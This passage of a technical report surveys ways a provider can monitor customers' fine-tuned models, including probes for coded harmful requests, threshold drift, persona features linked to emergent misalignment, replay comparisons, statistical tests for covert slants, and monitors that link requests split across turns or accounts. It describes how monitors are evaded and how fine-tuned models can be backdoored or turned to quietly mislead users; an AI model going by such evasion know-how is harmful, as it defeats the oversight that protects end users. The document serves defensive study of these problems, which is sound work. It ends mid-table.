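The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct separately on each of their datasets. Some versions learned ordinary skills, such as answering questions about proteins. Seven learned to answer harmful requests written in code, as the fraudster's model might. The researchers trained the probe on four of these seven and on four kinds of harmless version. It uses the activations from one middle layer at the last token.

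The probe detected 96.8%, 99.3% and 99.5% of the harmful requests in the three coded versions it had not seen. OpenAI's moderation classifier detected almost none, because the text looked like gibberish or harmless prose. A separate Claude model did well on most codes but caught only 45.8% of requests in its worst case, although its prompt included examples and an instruction to look for codes. The fine-tuned model itself, when asked to judge the requests, caught 87.4% in its worst case, but a customer could train a model to give false answers.

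The probe was right at least 99.6% of the time on the harmless versions, counting both ordinary questions and plainly worded harmful ones. Youstra and colleagues describe its false positive rate as low to moderate.

These results probably overstate how well the probe detects harm. All the coded requests in the test were harmful, so a probe that flagged anything in code would have scored just as well. A provider might accept such a probe, since few customers need to write in code, but it wouldn't help with the investment adviser or the pharmacy. The probe also did poorly when trained only on plain text, so a provider would have to create some harmful versions of its own to train it on. The researchers didn't test the probe on live traffic or against customers who know about it and try to get round it.

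### Whether old probes still work after fine-tuning

A provider could instead train one probe on the original model and use it for every customer's fine-tuned model, which takes less compute. The 2026 evidence on whether this works is mixed, partly because researchers measured different things.

Many of these studies use the AUC, the probability that a monitor gives a random harmful example a higher score than a random harmless one, which ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect ranking. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes for four kinds of content on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then applied them unchanged after fine-tuning and after quantisation, which stores the weights with less precision to save memory. Quantisation rarely made the probes much worse. After fine-tuning, the AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of the combinations of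 probe, layer and model. In about 14%, it dropped below 0.70, a level Duan counts as unusable.

Probes for personal information lost the most accuracy and probes for refusals the least. In a smaller check, probes that read the model's answer lost more accuracy (0.08) than probes that read the prompt (0.03), which is a drawback for monitoring outputs.

Other work is more encouraging. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) finds that probes can keep working in distilled successors, models trained on another model's answers. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) studied 16 updates of public models. The AUC of a harmfulness probe never changed by more than 0.006 in their main comparisons. They trained each probe on 3,200 prompts and used its best layer, whereas Duan used at most about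 600 prompts and counted all six layers tested. These differences may explain much of the disagreement.

But Shire and Kim also found that a probe with an almost unchanged AUC can perform much worse at its old threshold. If training raises every score by the same amount, harmful prompts still score higher than harmless ones, so the AUC stays the same, but many more harmless prompts now cross the threshold. After one update of Mistral-7B, the false positive rate rose from 1% to 15%. For the pharmacy chain, that would mean 150 false alarms a day instead of ten. After another Mistral update, the scores fell instead, and the probe's recall dropped from 74% to 37%.

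Those updates came from the models' developers and were mostly larger than a customer's training job. Shire and Kim also fine-tuned Mistral-7B nine times with adapters, which is closer to what customers do. Training on general instructions raised the false positive rate to around one and a half times its target in the worst layer. Training on conversations about safety raised it to at least ten times the target in the worst layer, although one of the two safety datasets overlapped with the test questions. A hospital or security firm whose training file is full of dangerous subjects might see a similar shift, but Shire and Kim did not test this.

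The provider can correct the threshold with little effort by keeping a set of harmless prompts, running them through each new fine-tuned model and choosing the threshold that flags 1% of them. This brought the false positive rate back to within 4% of its target in all nine cases Shire and Kim tried. The provider should choose the prompts itself, since a customer could include harmful ones and raise the threshold. Resetting the threshold doesn't guarantee good recall, which ranged from 35% to 72% afterwards.

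If the ranking itself has deteriorated, the provider can translate the new model's activity back into the old model's terms. Duan runs the same unlabelled prompts through both models and fits a matrix $A$ that maps the new activity $h_{\text{ft}}(x)$ onto the old. The unchanged probe then scores

$$p\bigl(A\,h_{\text{ft}}(x)\bigr).$$

By Duan's criteria, this repaired all 111 cases that needed repair. But in all nine of Shire and Kim's fine-tuned models, one version of the method still left the false positive rate more than 50% off target, so a provider that uses it should also reset the threshold.

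*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) warns that an unchanged probe's score can fall during fine-tuning while the bad behaviour continues. The danger is greater there than in ordinary customer training, because the paper's training deliberately pushes the score down. Still, if a provider keeps using its old probes after a customer retrains a model, fewer alerts are weak evidence that the model has improved.

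### Looking for features that have grown stronger

A probe looks for one kind of content. A sparse autoencoder gives a broader view by breaking a model's activity into many components, called features, of which only a few are active at a time:

$$a \approx \sum_i f_i v_i.$$

Here $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $f_i$ is its strength. A provider can run the same prompts through both models to see which features have become stronger. People can often work out what these features represent from the texts that activate them most.

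In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) compared GPT-4o with versions they had trained on good and bad code and on good and bad advice in eight fields, including health and personal finance. They measured the average strength of 2.1 million features on 44 prompts before and after training. Several of the features that grew stronger in misaligned models related to sarcasm or unpleasant characters. One, which they called the "toxic persona", responded most to quotations from morally questionable characters.

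To test whether the features affected behavior, the researchers increased or reduced them. Strengthening the toxic persona feature made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it made misaligned versions behave better. The change in this single feature after fine-tuning separated all the misaligned models they examined from all the aligned ones.

It also gave an early warning. When 5% of the training data was insecure code or subtly wrong health advice, the feature was already noticeably stronger, although the models scored zero on the misalignment test. Health models began to show misalignment on the test when about 25% of the data was bad, and code models at about 75%. This is promising for the pharmacy chain, whose file contains a minority of wrong answers. But the experiment used invented bad advice, while the chain's wrong answers are old staff replies that were correct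 when written, so they may not affect a feature that represents malicious characters.

Wang and colleagues point out that their case was fairly easy, because they already knew what misbehaviour they were looking for and had prompts that brought it out. When they ranked features using only the training data, without those prompts, the toxic persona and three sarcasm features still came in the top 100, but someone would have had to recognise these features as a warning. Wang and colleagues didn't try the method on live traffic.

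A provider can build such a monitor before any customer model becomes harmful. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes extracting the relevant directions before any misaligned version exists.

Parekh (2026), in *CANARY*, reduces the comparison to a single score. For each prompt $x$, it takes the difference in activity between the two models, $\Delta h(x)$, and calculates

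$$S(x) = \bigl\lVert \mathrm{Dec}\bigl(\mathrm{mask}(\mathrm{Enc}(\Delta h(x)))\bigr) \bigr\rVert^2.$$

The autoencoder first breaks the difference down into features (Enc). The mask removes the features associated with style and formatting, Dec reconstructs the difference from the remaining features, and the score measures the size of the result. The method needs only 10 to 30 prompts, and neither model has to generate a response.

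Parekh mixed harmful medical advice into otherwise good medical training data. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, the score separated contaminated models from clean ones with an AUC of 1.000 even when only 1% of the examples were harmful. An output-based method didn't detect the contamination until 7.5% of the examples were harmful. Harmless training on a legal persona didn't raise the score.

These figures should be treated with caution because they come from only four models, with between 0.5 and 2 billion parameters. Parekh says the main test used several training runs at each level of contamination, but doesn't say how many. The scores of contaminated and clean models were almost as far apart at 1% contamination as at 20%, which is odd for a score that is supposed to measure contamination. The result was also weaker for SmolLM2, with an AUC of about 0.82, and for Qwen models trained with a small adapter,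 at 0.82 to 0.86. Google's customers train adapters, so the Qwen adapter result may be the most useful one for a provider.

CANARY checks a finished model rather than live requests, and it needs clean fine-tuned models for comparison. A provider that hosts thousands of ordinary customers' models has plenty to use if it can tell which ones are clean.

### Replaying live prompts through the original model

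The simplest comparison is between answers. The provider runs a live prompt, including the customer's instructions, through the original model and compares its answer with the fine-tuned model's. If the customer's model is an adapter on top of the original, the same servers can run the original by leaving the adapter out.

The comparison is easy for the fraudster's plainly worded requests, because the original model refuses to write the bank message and the fine-tuned model writes it. A reviewer who sees both models' answers to a coding request may notice that only the poisoned assistant's answer leaves out a security check. The original model might discuss several kinds of pension where the fine-tuned investment adviser recommends one fund.

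The provider can also skip the second answer and ask how likely the original model would have been to write the first one. For an answer with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$ to prompt $x$, the average difference is

$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log \frac{p_{\text{ft}}(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})}{p_{\text{orig}}(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})}.$$

A value near zero means the original model could easily have written the same text. Calculating the value takes less compute than generating another answer, because the original can process the finished text in one pass.

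The average can hide a small but dangerous change. If the fine-tuned model gives a wrong dose a probability of 0.9 and the original gives it 0.001, that token adds 6.8 to the sum but raises the average over a 200-token answer by only 0.034. The pharmacy's house style could easily make a larger difference. Looking for the most surprising tokens instead would pick out the dose, but also every product name missing from the original's training data.

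Two published experiments have tested similar measures, neither on live traffic. Zhong and Raghunathan used the overall difference in internal activity between the two models as a baseline for five models with hidden triggers. At a 2% false positive rate, it detected 97.4% and 96.5% of triggered prompts for two of the models, but only 51.8%, 19.8% and 11.5% for the others. Parekh compared the probabilities that the two models gave to possible next tokens and got an AUC of 0.96, the same as CANARY's on that task, but the test only measured how well the difference picked out harmful prompts on one very small model. OpenAI used real conversations in its replays, but it graded the new answers instead of comparing each pair of answers.

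Replay costs more than a probe, so a provider would normally use it on a sample. Suppose that generating the second answer costs as much as the first and that an AI reviewer costs half as much again. Replaying 1% of requests then adds

$$0.01 \times (1 + 0.5) = 0.015,$$

or 1.5%, to the cost of running the model. At one cent per answer, Indeed's 20 million messages would cost $200,000 a month and the replay another $3,000. If the trigger occurs once in 10,000 requests, about 20 of the 2,000 triggered answers would be in the sample. The pharmacy chain produces so few answers that the provider could replay all of them for $15 a day. That would more than double the cost of running the model, but it may be a reasonable price for the first month.

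Some differences are ordinary variation, which the provider can measure by running the original twice on some of the prompts. Replay isolates the effect of the training, so it can't detect harm that comes from somewhere else. For example, if the investment company puts its sales pitch in the instructions, the original model will receive the same instructions and may recommend the same fund. Replay also misses any wrong dose that the original model would have given too.

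### Deciding whether a change is a fault

Even harmful training produces mostly harmless changes. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) examined the features that changed most in models trained to be misaligned. Most concerned things such as conversation structure or particular words. Among the rest, features for manipulation, sarcasm, roleplay and jailbreaks grew stronger, while features for refusal, empathy and responding to a crisis weakened.

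The provider can use that pattern to decide where to look, but honest customers can also produce parts of it. A games company that trains a model to write a villain's dialogue would probably strengthen the toxic persona. A security firm may want fewer refusals, and a bank may want less small talk and sympathy. If the provider removed these features from the monitor, it could no longer detect the customers the monitor was built to catch.

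Useful and dangerous changes inside the model may be impossible to separate cleanly. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe et al., 2026) looked for directions specific to safety in five open models from the Llama and Qwen families. The directions that strengthened safe behaviour also strengthened useful behaviour, and harmful and harmless prompts activated overlapping parts of the models. These results don't rule out successes like OpenAI's with one strong, recognisable feature, but they make a general detector of "unsafe change" look unlikely.

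The customer's training file can help, since it shows what the customer openly asked the model to learn. If a company trains a model on car manuals and it starts giving different advice about pensions, the file doesn't explain the change, and the provider has good reason to investigate. If the games company's file is full of villains, a stronger toxic persona is much less surprising, though the provider might still check that the model acts like a villain only within the game.

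The provider can also trace a suspicious change back to the training examples that caused it. *Probe based data attribution*, by Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models, describes a test on OLMo 2 7B, which had learned during training to comply with some harmful requests it used to refuse. The researchers used a probe to find the examples responsible. Removing them and retraining the model reduced the harmful behaviour by 63% without a loss in general performance. A list of suspect training examples would be much more useful to the pharmacy chain than a warning that its model had changed.

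Starting from the investment adviser's answers, the same search would find the training examples that recommend one fund to everyone who mentions retirement. The file would show that the company wanted the model to sell that fund, but the provider would still have to decide whether the advice is unfair to end users. That question can't be settled from either model's weights, and showing that the advice is unfair may take statistics on many paired answers.

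## Harms that appear only across many outputs

An expert might find nothing wrong with any single answer the investment adviser gives about retirement. The harm becomes visible only when someone counts how often the adviser recommends the fund with the highest fees, checks which users get that recommendation, and compares the rate with the original model's. A monitor that examines one answer at a time can't do this, however accurate it is.

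### Slants, rare faults and divided projects

Three kinds of harm build up in this way.

Fine-tuning can slant a model's advice or recommendations in a way that no single output reveals. For example, a software company might sell manufacturers a purchasing assistant that it describes as independent, while taking money from supplier A. The original model recommends A in 20% of comparable requests, and the fine-tuned model does so in 25%. Over 100,000 requests, that is 5,000 more recommendations for A. A reviewer couldn't call any of them wrong, because A is a reasonable choice that the original model often makes too.

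**Rare small faults.** Any coding model sometimes writes code that doesn't check what a user has typed into a form. If the original model omits the check in 1% of its answers and a fine-tuned version omits it in 1.5%, a programmer who finds one case will take it for an ordinary mistake, and may be right.

Someone can split a harmful project into requests that each look like normal work, then put the results together elsewhere. Counting how often each kind of answer appears won't reveal this, because no kind has to become more common. The evidence is in how the requests fit together. A fraudster whose fine-tuned model already does what he asks would divide his work only to get past the provider's monitor.

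### How slanted answers change people's choices

A slant matters only if it influences people. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested this with 299 Americans, about half Republicans and half Democrats. They randomly assigned each participant a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. They created the slant with hidden instructions rather than fine-tuning, and told participants about it only at the end.

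In one task, participants played a mayor dividing money among public safety, education, veterans' services and welfare. They proposed a budget, discussed it with a model and submitted a final version. Democrats who had talked to the conservative model cut the share for education by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who had talked to the liberal model cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0. All four changes differed significantly from those of participants who had talked to the neutral model.

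In the other task, participants learned about obscure political topics, such as covenant marriage, by chatting with the model. Democrats moved towards the conservative model's position, and Republicans moved towards the liberal model's position on topics that conservatives usually support. But on topics that liberals usually support, the liberal model didn't move either group further than the neutral model, which also shifted people in a liberal direction. About 81% of participants opened by asking what the topic was, so a monitor that read only their prompts would have found nothing suspicious.

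This experiment shows that a short conversation can move people's choices, even against their own party's usual view. But the slant was strong. On a standard political questionnaire, the liberal model took a position on every question and the conservative model on 94%, while the neutral model declined to take one on 76%. The experiment therefore can't show what a five-point preference for one supplier does to a buyer. It also can't show how long any effect lasts, because the researchers measured opinions straight after the conversation.

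### Testing for a five-point slant

To test the purchasing assistant, the provider collects answers from both models to comparable requests and counts the recommendations of supplier A. This is an *aggregate test*, a statistical test on many outputs together. The provider accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if the models behave alike, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the slant if it is real (80% "power"). The number of answers it needs from each model is approximately

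$$n = \frac{(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}.$$

Here $p_1 = 0.20$ and $p_2 = 0.25$ are the two shares. The normal distribution gives $z_\alpha = 1.96$ for the 5% level and $z_\beta = 0.84$ for 80% power. The result is about 1,090 answers from each model.

A provider with 10,000 customer models would get about 500 false alarms from this test even if no model had a slant. The usual correction divides the 5% false-alarm rate by the number of tests, which gives each model a 0.0005% chance of a false alarm. That raises $z_\alpha$ to 4.56 and the number of answers needed to about 4,060.

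| Share of answers recommending A after fine-tuning (20% before) | Answers needed from each model, one model tested | Answers needed from each model, 10,000 models tested |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 290 | 1,080 |
| 25% | 1,090 | 4,060 |
| 22% | 6,510 | 24,200 |
| 21% | 25,600 | 95,300 |

Testing 10,000 models instead of one takes less than four times as many answers per model. The size of the slant affects the number of answers needed much more. An assistant with 100 comparable requests a day would produce 4,060 answers in about six weeks, but detecting a slant of one point would take more than two and a half years.

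The one-point row also applies to some targeted slants. If the assistant favours A only for ball bearings, and a fifth of requests concern them, an increase in A's share of those answers from 20% to 25% raises its overall share to only 21%. A provider that tested one model's ball-bearing answers separately would need only 1,090 of them, or about 5,450 requests in all, but it would have to know which product to test.

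### Why the prompts must be comparable

A difference between two shares can come from the requests instead of the model. Suppose that the original model recommends A in 10% of small orders and 30% of large ones, because A gives good discounts on bulk purchases. With equal numbers of small and large orders, the overall share is 20%. One customer's buyers place three large orders for every small one. For them, an unchanged model would recommend A in

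$$0.75 \times 30\% + 0.25 \times 10\% = 25\%$$

of answers. This is exactly the figure that looked like a slant, and a larger sample would only make the false conclusion look more certain.

Replaying the customer's own prompts through the original model removes this problem and often makes the test more sensitive. The test then depends only on the prompts where the two models disagree. If the fine-tuned model switches to A on 7.5% of prompts and away from A on 2.5%, the difference is still five percentage points, but about 310 prompts are enough to test one model. Replaying does not reduce the number of prompts needed if the models' answers to the same prompt vary as much as answers to different prompts.

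The calculations also assume that answers are independent, which is less accurate when buyers send the same question every week. If each buyer sends 20 requests and the answers to the same buyer have a correlation of 0.1, the unpaired test needs 2.9 times as many answers, about 3,160 instead of 1,090.

### Testing while the answers arrive

A fixed test gives a result only at the end, but a provider would prefer to check every day and stop once it has enough evidence. Repeating an ordinary test makes false alarms more likely. A test at the 5% significance level, applied at ten evenly spaced points, will raise a false alarm about 19% of the time.

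*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) presents a *sequential test*, which lets a provider check the evidence after every answer. The test works like a bet that two models behave differently. A gambler starts with $1 and bets again on each new prompt. If the models behave alike, no strategy makes money on average, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most one in 20. The provider can therefore raise the alarm when the gambler reaches $20, and the chance of a false alarm is at most 5% however long the monitoring continues.

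After prompt $t$, the gambler's wealth is

$$W_t = W_{t-1} \times \frac{1 + \phi(b_t) - \phi(b'_t)}{e^{\epsilon}},$$

where $b_t$ and $b'_t$ are the scores of the original and fine-tuned models' answers, $\phi$ determines the bet, and $\epsilon$ is the amount of change that the provider tolerates.

For the purchasing assistant, an answer scores 1 if it recommends A and 0 otherwise. With $\phi(0) = 0.25$, $\phi(1) = -0.25$ and no tolerance, the wealth grows by half when only the fine-tuned model recommends A, halves when only the original does, and stays the same when they agree. At the rates of 7.5% and 2.5% above, it reaches $20 after roughly 240 prompts on average. For 10,000 models, the alarm threshold rises to $200,000, which takes roughly 950 prompts to reach.

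This bet suits a slant of exactly this size, which the provider wouldn't know in advance, so Richter and colleagues train a neural network on the earlier answers to place each new bet. They fine-tuned three open-weight models to remove their safety training and saved ten versions of each. They then tried the test using prompts that tend to draw out toxic language and a program that scores toxicity. For Llama 3 8B, the test detected even the versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time within 2,000 samples, and it detected larger changes with fewer samples. When they compared each original with itself, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%.

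The tolerance is useful because customers pay for their models to change somewhat. But Richter and colleagues measured toxicity on prompts chosen to provoke it. A mild commercial slant in ordinary traffic would probably take longer to detect.

### Counting faults with an imperfect scanner

The same calculation applies to rare faults. To distinguish a 1.5% rate of missing input checks from a 1% rate, the provider needs about 7,750 answers from each model, assuming it recognises every fault.

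Suppose 1% of the original model's answers and 1.5% of the fine-tuned model's contain security faults. A scanner that finds 60% of the faults and wrongly flags 5% of sound answers would flag 5.55% of the original model's answers and 5.83% of the fine-tuned model's. Most of those flags would be false, so the scanner would be nearly useless for judging single answers. It can still detect the difference between the two models in aggregate, but the provider needs about 111,000 answers from each, 14 times as many as with a scanner that makes no mistakes. A busy coding service could produce that number in a day or two.

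This depends on the scanner making the same mistakes on both models. If the customer's training changes the layout of the code and the scanner wrongly flags 5.3% of sound answers instead of 5%, the provider will eventually mistake a formatting difference for a fault. Someone should read a sample of flagged answers from each model before acting on the result.

### Finding the question

All of these tests require someone to decide in advance what to measure, such as how often the purchasing assistant recommends supplier A. If the provider measures toxicity instead, it will not detect a skew in the assistant's recommendations, however many outputs it tests.

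When the possible answers form a list, the provider can test them all. Checking 1,000 suppliers in each of 10,000 models takes ten million tests, but correcting for that many tests raises the number of answers needed only from 4,060 to about 6,220. Many other slants can't all be listed in advance. For example, an adviser might mention fees less often to older people, or sound more urgent when someone has just inherited money.

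Alternatively, software can sort the traffic and show people what it contains. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built for this. A model answers the same question about every conversation, such as what task the user wanted done, and leaves out private details. The system converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. It then groups nearby embeddings, has a model write a title and summary for each group, and arranges the groups in a hierarchy that analysts can browse.

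Tamkin and colleagues checked Clio on 19,476 synthetic conversations whose topics they knew. Clio assigned 94% to the right category, compared with 5% for guessing. Running it on 100,000 conversations cost an estimated $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent per conversation.

In real traffic, Clio found a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. Staff investigated the accounts, concluded that someone was coordinating them, and removed them. Clio also showed that Anthropic's classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

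Grouping the outputs of a customer's fine-tuned model by what end users asked for would show that many users want suppliers, which the provider already knows. If the provider instead grouped the outputs by asking "Which company did the answer recommend?", it could count how often each supplier came up and compare the counts with the original model's. Someone would still have to think of checking recommendations, but would not need to single out supplier A in advance.

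To protect privacy, the ordinary version of Clio discards groups of conversations that come from too few accounts. All of a customer's traffic may come from one account, so this safeguard could remove the groups a monitor needs to see. Anthropic's safety investigations don't use the safeguard. They also cover some traffic from Anthropic's developer interface, though the published results come only from individual users of Claude.ai. Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio isn't useful for rare behaviour, even when the consequences are serious. Clio might reveal the slanted supplier advice, but it would probably miss the pharmacy's one wrong dose in 10,000 answers, because that answer would be grouped with many ordinary questions about medicines.

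Anthropic later added hierarchical summarisation, in which a model summarises single interactions and then summarises the summaries. This can reveal harms, such as click farms, that are not visible in any single interaction. This and the earlier method both helped in the investigations that Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes. *Urania* (2025) adds a formal privacy guarantee to this kind of conversation analysis by using only keywords that several conversations share.

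Anthropic also let outside partners, including the evaluation organisation METR, run analyses on conversations from April and May 2026. That pilot left out all business and developer-interface customers, so it can't show how well the method works on customers' products.

OpenAI takes a similar view of misuse. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse* quotes the company as focusing on "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions". OpenAI said it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, including scams and influence campaigns. In these cases people misused a model, which leaves different traces from a model quietly misleading its end users.

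### Having a model describe the difference

A more direct way to find a slant is to give a language model pairs of answers, one from each version, and ask how they differ. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) describes one procedure:

1. A language model lists the differences between the two answers to each prompt.
2. Software groups similar differences from all the prompts.
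3. A language model sums up each group as one statement, such as "recommends supplier A".
4. The procedure assigns each statement to the model that accounts for most of the differences in that group.

The paper compares this simpler procedure with a method that runs both sets of answers through a third model and looks for internal features that are active more often for one set. It finds the simpler procedure competitive. *BehaviorBox* (2025) has the related aim of finding differences in performance, and proposes hypotheses that other methods can test.

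Detecting a small shift requires many pairs. The procedure in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) typically shows a language model 20 pairs at a time and asks it to state how the two models' outputs differ. In 20 pairs, the original purchasing assistant would recommend A about four times and the fine-tuned one about five times, a difference nobody would notice. Listing differences pair by pair over 1,000 comparable prompts would work better. At the earlier rates, only the fine-tuned model would choose A in about 75 pairs, and only the original would in about 25.

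A sample of either size works only if its prompts elicit the slant. *Simple LLM Baselines* uses 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and few of those prompts are likely to be about ball bearings. The provider should use the customer's live prompts, which it has.

A proposed difference may also be a coincidence. If 1,000 suppliers are each tested at the 5% level, about 50 will appear to differ between two identical models, and a language model looking for patterns will find one. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects* therefore proposes statements using some of the prompts, then runs a blinded test of whether each statement can tell the two models' answers to the remaining prompts apart. A provider could likewise have a language model suggest "supplier A" from last month's answers, then run the aggregate test on this month's.

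### Monitors that read a series of requests

To detect a harmful task split across several requests, the provider needs a monitor that keeps information from earlier exchanges. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compared monitors on conversations in which a user splits a harmful task this way when using an AI agent, and on similar harmless conversations. Four of the monitors, all running on Google's open-weight Gemma 4, show the effect of memory.

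| What the monitor reads and judges | AUC | Recall at a false positive rate of up to 10% | Conversations with a first flag at the right time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message only | 0.904 | 78.4% | 33.4% |
| The whole conversation; intent of the requests | 0.960 | 95.6% | 16.6% |
| The whole conversation; the agent's current action | 0.952 | 94.3% | 43.3% |
| Quotations picked from the conversation | 0.953 | 93.2% | 49.5% |

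Reading the whole conversation raised recall considerably, but the timeliness results in the last column are less encouraging. Pramod and colleagues count a flag as timely if it comes between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the task. Most of the flags that weren't timely came too early, often at preparatory steps that did no direct harm. Flagging too early would be a serious fault in a monitor that stops work automatically, but a provider that reviews conversations before acting might not mind.

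A false positive rate of 10% is far too high for ordinary traffic, where nearly all conversations are harmless. On most models, the monitors that judged the agent's actions also flagged 28% to 48% of conversations in which the agent refused at the first harmful step, even though it had done nothing harmful.

What a monitor judges matters as much as how far back it reads. Pramod and colleagues also tested attacks in which an outsider hides an instruction in an email or web page that the agent reads. The monitor that looked for harmful intent in the requests did little better than guessing (an AUC of 0.521), while the one that judged the agent's actions scored 0.985. Judging actions is therefore the better choice for a customer whose agent reads messages from strangers.

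One model wrote all the conversations in this benchmark, and live conversations may be harder to monitor. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) found that computer-using agents are substantially harder to monitor than chatbots, even when the monitor can read the agent's reasoning or use hierarchical summaries.

### Linking requests from different accounts

Someone can also spread a project over several accounts, so that no single conversation contains enough of it to reveal the harm. In a 2025 espionage campaign against about thirty targets, attackers gave Claude small tasks that seemed innocent. Anthropic later identified the campaign by piecing together evidence from separate sessions.

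*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that connects related requests across accounts as they arrive. An ordinary monitor first scores each request for suspicion. The system then groups the request with similar earlier ones from any account. When a group accumulates enough moderately suspicious requests, or a new request looks suspicious by itself, a language model reads the related requests together and decides whether to allow the new one.

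The researchers hid cyberattack exercises in traffic from ordinary coding and web tasks. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the linking monitor caught 81% to 87% of the attacks and refused something in 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations. The ordinary monitor caught 75% and refused something in 2.7% of harmless conversations. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the linking monitor caught 65.8% and the ordinary one 55%, both at a false positive rate of about 1.5%. The linking monitor added almost no delay for about 99% of traffic, because the language model rarely had to read a group.

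This is an improvement, but a limited one. Probably far fewer than one in 100 conversations in a provider's traffic are harmful, and Brown and colleagues found that the advantage shrinks as harmless traffic grows. Attackers who work hard to disguise their requests can still keep the parts out of the same group.

Fine-tuning makes linking requests easier in one way, because each fine-tuned model belongs to one customer and the provider can start by reading that customer's requests together, if it has kept them. Linking is harder when the customer has thousands of honest end users, because their unrelated requests arrive under the same account and the provider can't tell the users apart unless the customer labels them. No provider can link a request on its own servers to one that the same person sent to a competitor.

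### A shop that prefers its own goods

An electronics shop trains an assistant to recommend its own brand of headphones. The original model recommended that brand for 2% of comparable requests, and the fine-tuned model recommends it for 90%. An aggregate test would flag the change after a few answers, even though the shop has done nothing wrong. Shops may lawfully promote their own goods, shoppers know whose assistant they are using, and the shop paid for this change.

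The purchasing assistant's slant is only five points, but its seller calls it independent while taking supplier A's money. Any limit on the size of a slant that is high enough to allow the shop would also allow the purchasing assistant. The relevant differences between them are what each company tells its end users and who pays it.

The provider can see some of the relevant evidence. If the purchasing assistant's instructions tell it to present itself as independent, a reviewer can compare those instructions with the statistics, and the training file may show that someone chose the preference deliberately. A claim of independence on the company's website, or a contract with supplier A, wouldn't appear in the traffic.

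Even with all the facts, a reviewer needs a written rule to decide whether a pattern is a violation. Analysis found the accounts that were asking Claude for search-engine keywords. Each had made permitted requests, but Anthropic removed them because its usage policy forbids coordinated abuse. Before the 2024 US elections, Clio helped Anthropic find accounts that were writing campaign material. Such writing is ordinary in politics, but Anthropic's policy forbade using Claude for it.

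A provider could write a similar rule for slants. Before training, customers would declare which products, companies or causes their model should favour, and they would also tell their end users. The electronics shop could do this in one sentence. The monitor would look for undeclared preferences. The provider would only have to check whether the investment company had disclosed that it steers people who mention retirement towards its highest-fee fund, without judging whether the fund is good.

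Companies would have good reason to keep their declarations vague. A declaration like "The assistant promotes our products" would cover both the headphones and the expensive fund. The provider could demand more detail, but that would burden thousands of honest customers and give the provider a say in how they sell. Some customers also can't declare a slant because they don't know their model has one. If an outsider had planted the preference for supplier A in the training data, the provider would have reason to warn the customer rather than suspend their access.

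Disclosure may also protect end users less than it seems to. In the experiment by Fisher and colleagues, recognising the model's bias did not reduce its effect on participants, although those who said they knew more about AI were slightly less affected. Participants were not randomly assigned to notice the bias, and a clear label might work better than their own suspicion. But if the result holds for commercial advice, end users might still buy the expensive fund even if the investment company disclosed everything.

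## Privacy and the records that monitoring needs

A provider can score each output with a classifier immediately and then delete the text, but this won't catch the purchasing assistant that favours supplier A, because no single answer is evidence of the slant. To find it, the provider has to keep some data from each of several thousand requests. Those requests may contain a buyer's prices and plans or, at the pharmacy chain, details of children's illnesses, so customers and end users have good reasons to want them deleted.

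### How much a monitor has to remember

In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), Greyhound Research analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia argues that a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it keeps some record of it. That record doesn't always have to contain text.

For each model, an aggregate test for supplier A needs only a running count of comparable requests and another of answers that recommended A. The sequential test, with a fixed bet, needs only one number, the gambler's current wealth. Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor stores the highest and lowest values for each of 1,280 directions in a 32-layer model, or 2,560 numbers in all. A provider could also replay a prompt through the original model while handling the request, record whether only one of the two answers recommended A, and delete the prompt and both answers.

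Totals help only with questions that the provider chose beforehand. A total for supplier A from May is useless to someone who starts to suspect supplier B in June. Methods that search for unknown patterns, or that link the parts of a divided project, need the text or something made from it, such as summaries. Anyone who investigates an alert needs the same, because the pharmacy chain, for example, would struggle to correct its training file if it learned only that one of last week's answers contained a wrong dose.

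How long a provider keeps text also matters. At 100 comparable requests a day, the purchasing assistant takes about six weeks to produce enough answers for a provider that tests 10,000 models. A provider that deletes text after 30 days therefore has to add up each day's results before deleting the text they come from.

### Six ways of keeping records at OpenAI

OpenAI's developers can work under six different arrangements, which OpenAI describes in its guide to data controls.

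| Arrangement | What OpenAI keeps | How long | Who may read the text |
|---|---|---|---|
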